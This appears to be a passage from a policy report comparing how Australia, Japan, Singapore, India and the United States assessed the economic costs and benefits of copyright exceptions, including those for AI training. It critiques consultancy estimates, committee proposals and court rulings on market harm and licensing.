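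The $940 million is more than twice the $437.7 million in fees that the societies collected. Owners would be unlikely to spend $940 million to earn $438 million. They would give up on small licences, so the true loss could not exceed the value of those licences. The $940 million also conflicts with the GDP estimate. If every use becomes free, nobody has to negotiate, but the $940 million applies only if owners go on licensing the same uses one by one. PwC did not add the two figures, but it listed both as potential effects of fair use.

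For court costs, PwC assumed 70 copyright cases a year at $380,000 each, or $26.6 million. It then multiplied this by five to get $133 million a year, because American courts had decided about five times as many fair use cases as British courts had fair dealing cases.

Ernst & Young's analysts pointed out that the United States had four to five times Britain's population and six times its GDP over the same period, which could explain the whole difference. They also found that the $380,000 came from an estimate for patent litigation. They estimated current copyright court costs at $2.5 million to $16 million a year. In Singapore, copyright decisions per million people fell slightly after the 2005 reform, from 0.42 to 0.36 a year.

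PwC also multiplied all copyright cases by five, although most have nothing to do with exceptions. The Copyright Agency, one of PwC's clients, had found that an exception was a key issue in only four of 94 Australian judgments over six years. If only those cases became five times as common, there would be about three more a year, costing roughly $1 million at PwC's price per case.

### How PwC judged the benefits

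PwC put no dollar value on the benefits of fair use, but it looked for signs of them by comparing national income and investment per head in 44 countries with ratings of how freely each country's copyright laws let people use works. The ratings came from Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Countries with more flexible laws tended to be richer and invest more, but flexibility explained only about 9% of the variation in (the logarithm of) income and 20% in investment. PwC concluded that there was no firm evidence of a causal link. That is reasonable, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, but for the same reason the comparison cannot show that fair use has no benefit.

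Its second test compared the size of industries that rely on copyright exceptions. In 2007, they made up 12.9% of the economy in Australia and 10.5% in the United States. This shows that such industries can be large without fair use, but not whether they would have grown faster with it.

PwC treated its evidence from Singapore inconsistently. It rejected Ghafele and Gibert's finding that copying technology grew faster after the 2005 reform, because Singapore had changed several laws at once and exported most of its electronics. But it accepted a slowdown in the copyright industries' growth, from about 14% a year to 7%, as evidence that fair use had harmed creators, although the objection about simultaneous reforms applies there too.

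Critics focused on PwC's assumptions. PIJIP's *Evaluating the Benefits of Fair Use* (2016), a response by academics at American University in Washington, objected that PwC had simply assumed a large increase in free commercial use, a fivefold rise in court cases and the closure of every collecting society. *PWC report into 'fair use' now published*, by Screenrights, another of PwC's clients, summarised the outcome as significant costs with no evidence of matching benefits.

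### The government's study

The Department of Communications and the Arts commissioned Ernst & Young's *Cost benefit analysis of changes to the Copyright Act 1968* (2016), dated two months after PwC's study. Its baseline was also the existing law. Ernst & Young first assessed each purpose on the longer fair dealing list, then asked what fair use would add. It found too little reliable data for a conventional cost-benefit analysis, so it rated each effect with plus signs, minus signs and question marks, as the European Commission did in the same year.

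| Proposed purpose | Net rating | Figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Positive, not strong | About $1.5 million a year |
| Private copying | Positive, not strong | None |
| Technical uses such as search engines | Positive | None |
| Text and data mining | Ambiguous | $31 million to $41 million a year, as an illustration |
| Libraries and archives | Negligible | None |
| Education | Positive | At least $18.3 million a year moved from right holders to schools |
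| Orphan works | Positive | $10.3 million to $20.6 million a year in search costs, with equal benefits |

The orphan works row repeats the reasoning of British officials two years earlier, so the benefit is equal to the cost by construction.

For education, the analysts divided the $60 million that schools paid the Copyright Agency by the number of pages copied in each category. Freely available web pages accounted for $5.6 million, material displayed on classroom screens for $3.5 million and works with no identifiable owner for $9.2 million. These categories overlap, so their $18.3 million total may count some pages twice. But it leaves out universities and the separate licence for broadcasts, and a Canadian tribunal had just ruled that 98% of the copying by schools there was fair. The analysts therefore called their figure very conservative.

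They expected almost no effect on creative output. In a survey of Australian authors, those who wrote for education earned an average of $143,000 a year, only about 20% of it from writing. Collecting societies supplied 9% of their writing income, or roughly $2,600. In the Canadian proceedings, 60% of surveyed creators said that losing all of the society's royalties would not change how many works they produced, and 23% said they would produce fewer.

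This is better evidence than PwC's ratio because it concerns the income that would disappear. But it covers authors and not publishers, who decide which textbooks to commission. Some writers also depend on these fees much more than the average. The analysts cited the Canadian tribunal's view that lost fees cannot count as harm if the copying is fair. That view concerns the legal definition of harm, and an author who loses the income may write less whether or not the law counts the loss as harm.

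The positive rating for education has another weakness. The analysts correctly treated the $18.3 million as a transfer, but they then rated the effect on society as positive, partly because schools would get more value from public money. That benefit is largely the saving they had already treated as a transfer. They also argued that teachers could use digital technology more freely, which is a real gain, but they did not estimate it.

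Ernst & Young also tested PwC's concern about collecting societies. It found that licence income would stop covering the societies' education running costs only if more than 86% of educational copying became free. If the education licences collapsed at that point, transaction costs would rise by about $24 million a year. At 98%, transaction costs would fall by about $9 million a year, because so few uses would still need a licence. These results use PwC's factor of 18.

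Ernst & Young ranked fair use above the longer list of exceptions because courts could apply it to new technology without waiting for Parliament. Australia legalised home recording of television 22 years after American courts had accepted it as fair use. Ernst & Young acknowledged that research on flexible copyright and innovation was limited and inconclusive, but thought it reasonable to expect more innovation. PwC had reviewed much of the same research and counted no benefit from innovation. The two firms disagreed mainly about what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

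### The estimate for text and data mining

Ernst & Young's illustrative estimate of $31 million to $41 million a year for text and data mining relies on Jisc's figure of a 2% productivity gain, which British officials had used in 2012 and the European Commission also cited in 2016. Ernst & Young applied the 2% to 15,000 Australian researchers and valued the resulting 506,000 hours saved a year at $61 to $82 an hour. The analysts called the 2% "central but untested" and expected the true benefit to be smaller. But in their heading they attributed the gain to a copyright exception, as the British officials had done.

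They had no data on how much mining took place in Australia. Publishers reported little demand for licences, but some researchers might have been mining without permission. Australia ranked sixth in one international count of academic papers with "data mining" in the title, with 47 papers between 1989 and 2009, although it had no copyright exception for mining. So the law had not prevented such research, but the count cannot show how much more there would have been with an exception.

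The most specific evidence for an exception was about publishers refusing to license mining. When a British university purchasing body asked 17 major journal publishers to add mining to its standard licence, six agreed, six refused and five made significant changes. A single refusal can stop a research project that needs the whole literature, even if every other licence is free.

Publishers, however, said they might have to pay for extra server capacity. Elsevier's parent company told an EU review that 20 researchers crawling its website would noticeably slow it for everyone else. If publishers could not recover such costs, they might invest less in making their material available for mining. Library representatives replied that websites already handled heavier traffic and could block users who downloaded too much. The analysts could not verify either claim for Australia, so they rated the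 overall effect ambiguous.

They expected no significant loss of income for publishers, because mining does not usually produce a substitute for the original article. Where it did, they assumed a court would be less likely to find the copying fair. This matters for AI because a chatbot or image generator may compete with the works it was trained on. If courts excluded such training, developers would gain little from the exception, and if courts allowed it, right holders could lose income that the 2016 rating did not count.

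### The Productivity Commission's verdict in 2016

The Productivity Commission's *Intellectual Property Arrangements* recommended fair use in September 2016. The government published it in December with Ernst & Young's analysis, according to Smartcopying, the schools' copyright advice service. The Commission called Ernst & Young's work "a sound assessment" and listed five shortcomings in PwC's.

Two of the objections concerned Canada. Other causes may explain part of the decline in its publishing industry, and publishers in the neighbouring United States could easily supply Canadian schools when local firms withdrew, whereas Australia has no such neighbour. Another objection was that PwC had assumed every classroom use would be free, when courts would judge each case on its facts. Australian schools also spent more than $700 million a year on buying content, compared with about $90 million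 on collective licences, and had promised to keep paying for licences under fair use.

The Productivity Commission's objection that PwC assumed existing copyright law was optimal is less convincing. PwC did start from a market in balance, but measuring change from the current law is normal practice, and Ernst & Young did the same. The Commission also said PwC had concentrated on publishing, but the $1.3 billion included music and broadcasting, and PwC's error was applying publishing's ratio to them.

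The most useful criticism was that both consultancies had treated licence fees as transfers within Australia, although Australia imports far more copyright material than it exports. In a 2009 survey, 64% of the online material for which schools owed fees came from foreign websites. If payments followed the same split, ending $100 of fees would leave Australia $64 better off.

The effect could be the opposite for AI, as in Britain, if most of the developers buying licences are foreign. Analysts therefore cannot apply the favourable 2016 result to AI training without first establishing who buys the licences and who receives the payments.

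Even the Commission's own figures could change meaning as people repeated them. Chester (2017), the Commission's deputy chair, said in the speech *What is fair?* that schools paid more than $9 million a year for material freely available online. In Ernst & Young's breakdown, free web pages accounted for $5.6 million, and the $9.2 million figure was for works without an identifiable owner.

### The Commission's 2025 inquiry

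Australia did not adopt fair use. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission returned to the subject in an interim report on data and digital technology, seeking views on a fair dealing exception for text and data mining that would cover AI training. It also estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade.

That estimate was for AI as a whole, not the exception alone. Most of the expected gain would come from businesses using AI, and they can use models trained abroad without any change to Australian copyright law. If the exception accounted for 1% of the gain, it would be worth $1.16 billion, and at 0.1%, $116 million. The total gives no basis for choosing between these shares, or for ruling out that the exception adds nothing.

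The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception in October 2025, before the inquiry had finished. In its final report of 19 December, the Commission recommended that the government monitor AI and copyright for three years, including the market for licences to use open web material, the effect of AI on creators' royalties, and the limits that foreign courts set on exceptions for AI (Copyright Agency, *Productivity Commission reports released*, 2025).

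The first of these could show how much developers will pay for material that anyone can read online, a figure the 2016 studies lacked. Growth in the licensing market would strengthen the argument that an exception would cost right holders money. A lack of growth would be harder to interpret, because developers might find licensing too expensive or might be training in other countries.

Royalties are a less direct measure of an exception's effect. A songwriter's income could fall because listeners choose AI-generated music, even if the developer trained its model overseas and no Australian law affected the copying. Monitoring royalties would record that loss, but not how much of it a domestic exception had caused. Officials would need to separate royalties from AI licences, which an exception could remove, from royalties on ordinary sales and broadcasts, which AI could reduce under any copyright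 rule.

Foreign rulings affect the baseline because they help determine whether developers can avoid Australian licence fees by training abroad. If American courts require licences, an Australian exception would take more income from copyright owners but might also attract more developers. To test whether it attracts them, the government would also have to record how much AI training takes place in Australia and why firms train there.

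The three years end in December 2028. Officials will be able to compare that year with 2025 only if they record licence income and AI activity from the start. British officials did not do this when the UK's exception for text and data mining in research took effect in 2014.

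## Japan, Singapore and India: how the economic case was argued

Japan and Singapore appear to have published no estimate of what their exceptions for AI training would cost creators or bring in investment. Japanese officials instead ranked types of copying by how likely each was to hurt right holders, and Singapore's government based its case on its plans for a digital economy. In December 2025 an Indian government committee rejected such an exception and proposed a compulsory licence with royalties, but it did not propose a rate or forecast the effects.

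### Japan's three layers of harm

Japan had debated a general copyright exception since 2007, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, an academic article on the law parliament passed in 2018. Article 30-4 of that law lets anyone use a work if the aim is neither to enjoy it nor to help someone else enjoy it. Reading a novel for pleasure counts as enjoyment, but using a program to count its words does not. Companies may therefore mine works for profit.

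Japan's reasoning comes from an April 2017 report by the copyright subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs, a government advisory body. *Copyright System in Japan*, a guide from the copyright information centre CRIC, gives the motive as the need for new services that use AI and big data. The subdivision addressed the question of harm by sorting exceptions into three layers, in a diagram that *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, a commentary by the law firm Storia Law, reproduces. The first layer, which includes Article 30-4, contains uses that differ from the purpose for which people normally buy a work and that do not usually harm the right holder.

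The argument is that authors earn money from people who want to read, watch or listen to their works, so copying that never reaches an audience does not reduce their sales. This is convincing when the copying is done to count word frequencies. It is weaker for generative AI, because people enjoy the output, which may replace the works that the developer copied.

The argument also assumes that right holders earn nothing from the copying itself. This was nearly true at the time, as in the EU, because there was hardly any market in licences for AI training. By placing Article 30-4 in the first layer, officials were in effect predicting that this market would stay small, though they gave no figure.

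Article 30-4 does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. A company that sells a dataset made for analysis, for example, could argue that free copying destroys its only market. This condition lets courts respond to markets that officials did not foresee, but only after someone has copied the works and the owner has found out.

An estimate of the law's effect would also have needed to account for copying that was already legal. An older provision, Article 47-7, permitted some copying for computer analysis, and Storia Law concluded from a resolution that parliament attached to the 2018 law that anything lawful under the old rule would remain lawful. Anyone who compared Japanese AI investment before and after Article 30-4 took effect in January 2019 would therefore risk crediting the new article with activity that the old rule had already allowed.

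The later official review was about what the law means. WIPR, an intellectual property magazine, describes the exception as a flashpoint between developers and creators. It reports that in 2023 a committee in the Agency for Cultural Affairs began drafting a document to clarify how copyright applies to AI. This guidance can help an illustrator judge whether the exception covers a particular use, but it does not measure how much income illustrators have lost or how much AI development the exception brought to Japan.

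### Singapore's argument from growth

Singapore's Ministry of Law (2016) proposed an exception for text and data mining in a public consultation. Officials conceded that mining was less advanced in Singapore than in other countries but called it integral to Smart Nation, the government's programme for using digital technology. They also argued that a researcher can read a thousand articles without infringing copyright but may infringe it by having a computer analyse them, merely because the computer makes copies.

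This is a fair point about the researcher, but a chatbot trained on the same articles can answer questions for millions of people who might otherwise have read them. The officials also did not show that copyright was the reason mining lagged. Courts could already have accepted mining under Singapore's existing fair use rule, so much of the new exception's benefit would have come from legal certainty. To estimate that benefit, the officials would have needed to know how many firms had held back because of the legal risk.

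The ministry attached two main conditions. Users had to have legitimate access to the works, and they could sell their analysis but not the copies. In its example, a media monitoring company collects social media posts, food blogs and online reviews to find out what customers think of a fast food chain's new menu item. The company may sell its findings to the chain, but it may not simply pass on the material it collected.

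The closest officials came to an economic analysis was a paragraph about prices. They proposed that contracts should not be able to override the exception, and accepted that database owners might respond by raising subscription prices, even for subscribers who never mine data. A year earlier, British officials had lacked evidence in court for this "pricing-in" argument. Higher prices cannot help the food bloggers and reviewers in the ministry's own example, because they usually charge readers nothing.

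Singapore's government called text and data mining and its applications "crucial to fuelling economic growth" in its 2019 review report. BSA, a software industry association, quoted the phrase in its 2021 submission supporting the proposed exception, which by then was for "computational data analysis".

Edwin Tong, the second minister for law, introduced the bill that September. In *Second Reading Speech By Second Minister For Law, Mr Edwin Tong SC* (2021), he gave AI training as an example of what the exception would allow for both commercial and non-commercial users. He said users must not bypass paywalls, and that the exception would support the growth of Singapore's AI and technology sectors. He gave no figures for investment, jobs or lost licence fees.

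Elsewhere in the speech, Tong did consider publishers' income when he explained that a new exception for schools covered only free internet material, so educational publishers could continue to charge for their products. He offered no similar reasoning about mining. As with lawful access in the EU, the paywall condition does not help someone who publishes on a free website. The same bill also contained exceptions that allowed certain uses of sound recordings in return for payment to the owners, but Tong did not explain why mining should be free.

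Singapore's government held consultations instead of producing an estimate. Tong counted more than 500 responses since 2016, although these covered the whole copyright reform. An opposition member of parliament, He, called the mining exception helpful and necessary but said it remained to be seen whether the safeguards would be enough for copyright holders. Tong did not promise to review whether they were.

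No official evaluation of the exception's economic effects appears to have followed. The main independent study, *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, January 2026), is a legal one. It was published after discussions with people from Microsoft, a book publishers' association, broadcasters and law firms, among others. The report examines how the exception applies at each stage of building a model, from collecting data to testing the result, but has no chapter on right holders' income.

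Several of the legal questions it considers would nonetheless change who pays:

- **Machine-readable directives.** If developers had to obey the instructions that websites give to crawlers, owners of free websites would gain a power close to Europe's opt-out.
- **Contract terms.** If a subscription contract could forbid mining, publishers could sell permission to mine as a separate product.
- **Territorial scope and outsourcing.** These rules affect whether a firm can have another company do its copying, and in which country. They bear on the academy's further question of Singapore as an AI development hub.

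### Why an Indian committee chose a compulsory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. In the DPIIT working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the committee reported that most of the technology companies and groups it consulted wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining, though a few would have accepted an opt-out. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected all three options.

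According to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, the Indian committee objected to a free exception, warning that a "zero-price license" could lead people to produce too little human work in the long run. This standard economic argument for copyright supports some payment, but the amount depends on how strongly authors and publishers respond to lost income, which the committee did not estimate.

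India's government panel rejected an opt-out because small creators have little bargaining power. According to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*, the panel reasoned that these creators cannot check whether developers respect their opt-outs, and that large-scale opt-outs would shrink the datasets available to developers.

The committee believed that voluntary licensing failed because of transaction costs. If 20 developers each needed permission from 10,000 right holders, they would have to negotiate 200,000 agreements. If the developers instead paid one collecting body, and each right holder registered with it once, there would be 10,020 transactions.

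The committee therefore proposed to give developers an automatic licence to train on any work they can lawfully access, and right holders a legal claim to payment. Under the proposal, as summarised in the law firm BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, right holders could not withhold their works. A non-profit body run by their associations, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and pay anyone who had registered, including people outside those associations. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of the developer's worldwide revenue from the AI system, and courts could review the rate. Developers already earning money from models trained on protected works would also have to pay.

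A photographer whom no AI company would have approached would lose nothing by giving up the right to refuse, and would gain from any royalty. A large newspaper or film studio would lose more, because the power to refuse lets it negotiate a high price. But the automatic licence covers only lawfully accessed works, so a publisher with a paywall could still charge developers for access.

### What the royalty might cost

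The working paper proposes a way to calculate the royalty but does not propose a rate. The table shows what different rates would mean for a hypothetical developer that earns $10 billion a year worldwide, including $500 million from India.

| Royalty rate | Royalty on worldwide revenue | As a share of Indian revenue | Royalty if only Indian revenue counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | 2% | $0.5 million |
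| 0.5% | $50 million | 10% | $2.5 million |
| 1% | $100 million | 20% | $5 million |

The royalty does not depend on how many Indian works the developer used. CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, made this one of its main complaints in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026). It compared the royalty to a digital services tax aimed at American firms and warned that developers might leave out Indian material. In the example, a developer would have a financial reason to do so at a 1% rate if Indian works added less than $100 million a year to its profits. But Indian works also circulate on foreign websites, where developers would struggle to filter them out, and a company that wants Indian customers needs material in Indian languages.

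CCIA's point that other countries could imitate India is stronger. If 20 countries each charged developers 0.5% of worldwide revenue, the total would be 10%. A forecast that assumes India acts alone would leave out this combined charge.

Royalties from foreign developers would add to India's national income, but the gain would depend on how much CRCAT paid foreign authors, who normally receive the same copyright protection as domestic ones under international treaties.

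### The industry's dissent

Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, submitted a formal dissent to the committee in August 2025. It wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial mining of lawfully accessed works. Under its proposal, right holders could opt out by a machine-readable notice for public web pages, and by contract for everything else. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology backed the compulsory licence.

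CCIA also asked for an exception, which it said could include an opt-out for public web pages. It objected that the committee had no evidence of market harm, but also warned that fixed royalties would replace "high-value, direct commercial partnerships" between publishers and developers. If such deals are valuable, an exception that made them unnecessary would cost publishers money. CCIA answers that most deals are for access to content, such as archives, and not for the right to analyse it. That may be true of archives behind a paywall, but it is no reason to think publishers of free web pages would earn anything.

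The association also predicted that a royalty linked to worldwide revenue would discourage companies from building data centres in India, but it did not estimate the lost investment.

The Takshashila Institution, a think tank, made a different criticism in *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), arguing that a single official body cannot find the right price because prices emerge from bargaining between many buyers and sellers. This is a serious problem for the rate-setting committee, because the best evidence of what training rights are worth is what developers pay for them voluntarily, and a compulsory licence would remove most of the reason for such deals in India. The committee would have to rely on foreign deals or on Indian ones signed before the law changed.

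The think tank also doubted that the money would reach creators. It cited an Indian labour welfare fund with ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) as an example of officials collecting money and failing to pay it out. The reduction from 200,000 agreements to 10,020 dealings does not count the work of deciding how much each registered work earned.

### The Delhi High Court's ruling

While the committee was consulting, the Indian news agency ANI was suing OpenAI for training on its articles. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused ANI an interim injunction, a court order that would have applied until the trial. He took the provisional view that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing under existing law, as Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

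Bansal's reasons were partly economic. He said that developing a large language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources, and that an injunction would harm Indian developers and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free. His first reason is an argument against separate negotiations, but it does not show that the single royalty proposed by the DPIIT committee would be unaffordable for developers.

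The ruling also changes the baseline, as the pending EU judgment could in Europe. If training is already lawful without payment, the royalty would be a new cost to developers. If a later judgment reverses the ruling, a compulsory licence could make training cheaper for developers and reduce the income of owners who could have negotiated higher fees.

OpenAI has since challenged part of the decision, arguing in a court filing that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If it wins, a royalty based solely on copying would apply only to companies that train in India, though the government could still require payment as a condition of selling AI services there.

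The government had not settled its policy by then. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the second working paper, due in February, was still not ready. It is supposed to cover AI output, including who is liable when that output infringes copyright.

### Who has to show harm or benefit

The three governments dealt with the missing evidence by choosing a starting presumption, and the presumption determines who has to prove what.

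| | Harm to right holders | Benefit from AI | When evidence matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Presumed absent, unless the use causes unreasonable prejudice | Assumed | In a dispute, after the copying |
| Singapore | Not a condition of the exception | Assumed | Only if lawmakers reconsider the exception |
| India (proposed) | Presumed present | Measured by the developer's revenue | When the committee sets the royalty rate |

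A Japanese right holder can try to defeat the exception by showing serious harm. In Singapore, proof of lost income would not help in court if the developer had lawful access and met the other conditions, although it might persuade ministers to change the law. Under the Indian proposal, a right holder would only have to register to be paid, and a developer would owe money even if its training had harmed nobody. CCIA's complaint about the lack of evidence is therefore fair, but Japan and Singapore had no more evidence when they assumed that free training would do little harm.

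Japan's approach is difficult for right holders because they usually do not know what developers have copied. India's is easier to apply, since companies already record their revenue. But revenue does not show how much the copied works contributed to it, or how much their authors lost.

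## The United States: market harm judged by courts and the Copyright Office

American companies develop most of the world's most capable AI models, yet no US agency appears to have published an estimate of what unlicensed training costs right holders or adds to the economy. Other governments assessed these effects because they were deciding whether to create an exception. The United States already has fair use, and judges decide whether it covers a particular act of copying. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

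The fourth fair use factor is an economic question, and part of it resembles a counterfactual, because the judge must consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. But the judge relies on the evidence the two sides present, the ruling binds only them, and no one adds up the gains and losses for the country. The public's gains count mainly if they serve copyright's purpose, the creation of new works.

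### The economic questions of February 2025

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, has published two documents on the economics of training. In the first, *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, the Office's chief economist, Lutes (2025), collected the ideas of ten economists, including himself. Its stated aim was to "construct a scale upon which to weigh the evidence" and leave other researchers to supply the evidence.

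The harm depends largely on whether AI use replaces sales or adds to them. A newspaper loses income if a reader cancels a subscription because a chatbot summarises the stories, but not if the reader would never have subscribed. The economists' closest precedent is internet piracy, where studies found that each illegal copy displaced less than one sale on average. The effect of piracy on the creation of new works is less clear. Recorded music revenue fell by half, yet the production of new music did not decline, probably because digital technology also made music cheaper to record and distribute. Other research in the collection linked income lost to piracy with fewer and lower-quality new works. Piracy is an imperfect guide because a pirated song is a copy of the original and most AI output is not.

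Letting developers train for free could also harm readers. A publisher that earns advertising income from an open website might put its articles behind a paywall to make developers negotiate. The public would then lose free access even if training had not reduced the publisher's sales.

The economists also asked how much a particular source is worth to developers. They suggested measuring how much a model's performance would fall without the New York Times archive, and whether developers could make up the loss with online discussions of the same events. A newspaper could charge less if its archive were easier to replace. This test could understate the value of news as a whole, because removing one newspaper may barely matter while its competitors remain in the dataset. If a work is worth less to the developer than the lowest price its owner would accept, the economists consider it efficient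 for no deal to happen, barring effects on third parties.

### Three kinds of market harm

In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office identified three ways in which training can harm the market for a work.

**Lost sales** occur when people use a copy instead of buying the original. The Office thought these losses were clearest for datasets made to train AI, since a developer who copies one would otherwise have been a customer. It also counted pirated book collections, models that reproduce long passages, and chatbots that look up articles and summarise them as sources of lost sales. Its evidence was mainly examples from interested parties, such as broadcasters' complaint that an AI system had reproduced a local station's news stories almost word for word. The examples show that substitution can happen, but not how many sales are lost.

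Lost licence fees count as market harm only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", a test from earlier court cases. The Copyright Office pointed to licensing deals such as those that earned the picture agency Shutterstock $104 million in a year. It expected licensing to work best for large catalogues and worst for social media posts, reviews and other amateur material. Where licensing a type of work isn't feasible, there is no licensing market to harm. Training on blog posts could therefore be fair use while the same training on agency photographs is not.

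**Market dilution** is competition from AI works that do not copy any particular original. The Office's example was thousands of AI-generated romance novels taking sales from the human-written ones used in training. It conceded that this was "uncharted territory" and gave no figure for lost sales. The firmest number it cited came from a criminal case, in which prosecutors accused a man of fraudulently streaming AI-generated songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. Streaming services pay artists from a shared pool, so the money came from other musicians. But the case involved fake listening, so it does not show how many real listeners prefer AI songs.

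Critics mainly attacked dilution. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls it a fringe theory that too much creative work is bad. *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation*, from the think tank R Street Institute, describes the Office's reasoning on dilution and licence fees as economically flawed. The Office's defence is that the statute refers to any "effect" on a work's market.

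The economic objection has some force. When a reader buys a cheaper AI novel, the human author loses a sale but the reader gains, so the country may be no worse off. As with lost licence fees, the harm to the country depends on whether authors write less as a result. The Copyright Office did not estimate either effect. It found strong claims of public benefit on both sides, but none that would change the fair use balance.

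### Two rulings in June 2025

In 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on AI training within two days of each other. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, brought by three authors, and Judge Vincent Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, brought by thirteen authors. Both developers won on training, but the judges disagreed about market dilution.

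| Claimed harm | Copyright Office | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales from copied output | Counts | Authors did not allege it | No meaningful copying shown |
| Lost training fees | Count where licensing is feasible | Do not count | Do not count |
| Dilution | Counts | Does not count | Could decide a case, but authors had no evidence |

Alsup assumed that AI would produce an explosion of competing books, but held that this was no more relevant to copyright than the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. On licensing, Anthropic argued that the transaction costs would exceed the value of any deal, while the authors said that a market was emerging. Alsup found that the evidence could support either side. He assumed the authors were right, because in his view the law did not entitle them to that market anyway. He therefore did not decide whether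 a licensing market was viable, which an impact assessment has to determine first.

Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the right holders' group Copyright Alliance, makes the same objection. Chhabria's views on which works were at risk were expectations, not findings based on data. He expected AI to do little damage to sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but thought it could prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He also considered news and gardening guides more exposed than literary fiction.

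No expert got Meta's Llama models to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. In an earlier case, an appeal court found no significant harm when Google let users see snippets totalling up to 16% of a book.

### The evidence missing from *Kadrey*

The authors barely mentioned dilution. One of their experts referred to articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon, and Chhabria listed four things this left unproven:

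- whether Llama itself could write such books;
- whether they competed with the authors' particular books;
- how many sales they took;
- how much smaller the threat would be if developers could not copy the books.

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. The test covered only a short period after the release and could not show how later models might affect sales. But the authors produced no contrary data, so Meta won.

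The fourth gap matters most for governments. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world where developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books, not with a world without AI. Suppose a novelist would sell 10,000 copies without AI, 9,000 if developers trained only on older books whose copyright has expired, and 8,500 if they trained on copyrighted books too. The novelist loses 1,500 sales to AI, but only 500 of them to unlicensed copying. A British or Australian exception might cause none of those 500 lost sales if American developers would train on the same books anyway.

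### What the $1.5 billion settlement covers

However, Alsup ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies of books and keep them in a permanent library, since each pirated copy displaced a sale. He ordered a trial on that issue alone. The parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covers only past liability for the pirated works, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

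The settlement is therefore not the price of a licence to train. Anthropic paid to avoid a trial at which the jury could have awarded statutory damages, which do not require proof of the owner's actual loss. Dividing the settlement by seven million would not give a price per book either, because the library held several copies of some titles, including, by Alsup's count, five of one novel by Andrea Bartz.

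The ruling may even have lowered the price of a licence. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Alsup held that this was lawful and that training on the scans required no further payment. Under his reasoning, a developer can buy and scan a used copy instead of paying for a licence, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. A publisher could still charge for clean digital files or material that is not on sale.

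Meta's records are better evidence of what a developer might pay. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, though this was a possible budget rather than an agreed price. The talks went badly, partly because authors usually held the training rights and had no collective body to license them. Only one publisher proposed a price. Meta gave up after confirming that a pirate library already contained most of the books on offer. High transaction costs and a free alternative both discouraged a deal, and the case does not show whether Meta would have paid if it had been required to.

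### The circularity objection

Right holders argue that unlicensed training costs them the fee a developer would otherwise have paid. But the developer owes a fee only if the copying is not fair use, which is what the court is trying to decide. Always counting the missing fee as harm would mean that every copyright owner wins on the fourth factor, while never counting it would mean ignoring a working licensing market.

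In a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied journal articles, an appeal court counted lost licence fees as market harm because publishers already had a workable way to license such copies. The Copyright Office applies the same test to AI training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria replied that the test does not extend to "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose, and both thought training was highly transformative. Chhabria considered it irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed.

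The Office's approach could also discourage cautious developers from signing any licences, because each one gives the next plaintiff evidence that a market exists. Dilution does not have this problem, because it concerns sales of the books themselves.

An impact assessment can avoid the circularity by comparing income under two possible rules, which does not require deciding which one is right. But its baseline depends on court decisions, as it does in the EU and India.

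This uncertainty also affects the prices of existing deals. Suppose a licence would be worth $10 million to a developer that needed one, and the developer sees a 40% chance that courts will require it. Ignoring damages and legal costs, the developer would pay at most $4 million before the ruling. Analysts who used that price to forecast income under a licensing rule would underestimate it by more than half. If the developer was mainly buying access to a private archive, analysts might instead overestimate that income.

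### The New York Times case and the Justice Department

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in New York. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the newspaper argues that the companies' products substitute for its journalism. It also wants the judge to follow rulings by the Supreme Court and the regional appeal court, not the 2025 decisions from California.

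On 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department filed a 20-page statement supporting OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the statement as advisory, without legal weight, and apparently the government's first brief in the AI training cases. It is the closest thing to an official American position on the economics, but it is an argument in a lawsuit, not an assessment of costs and benefits.

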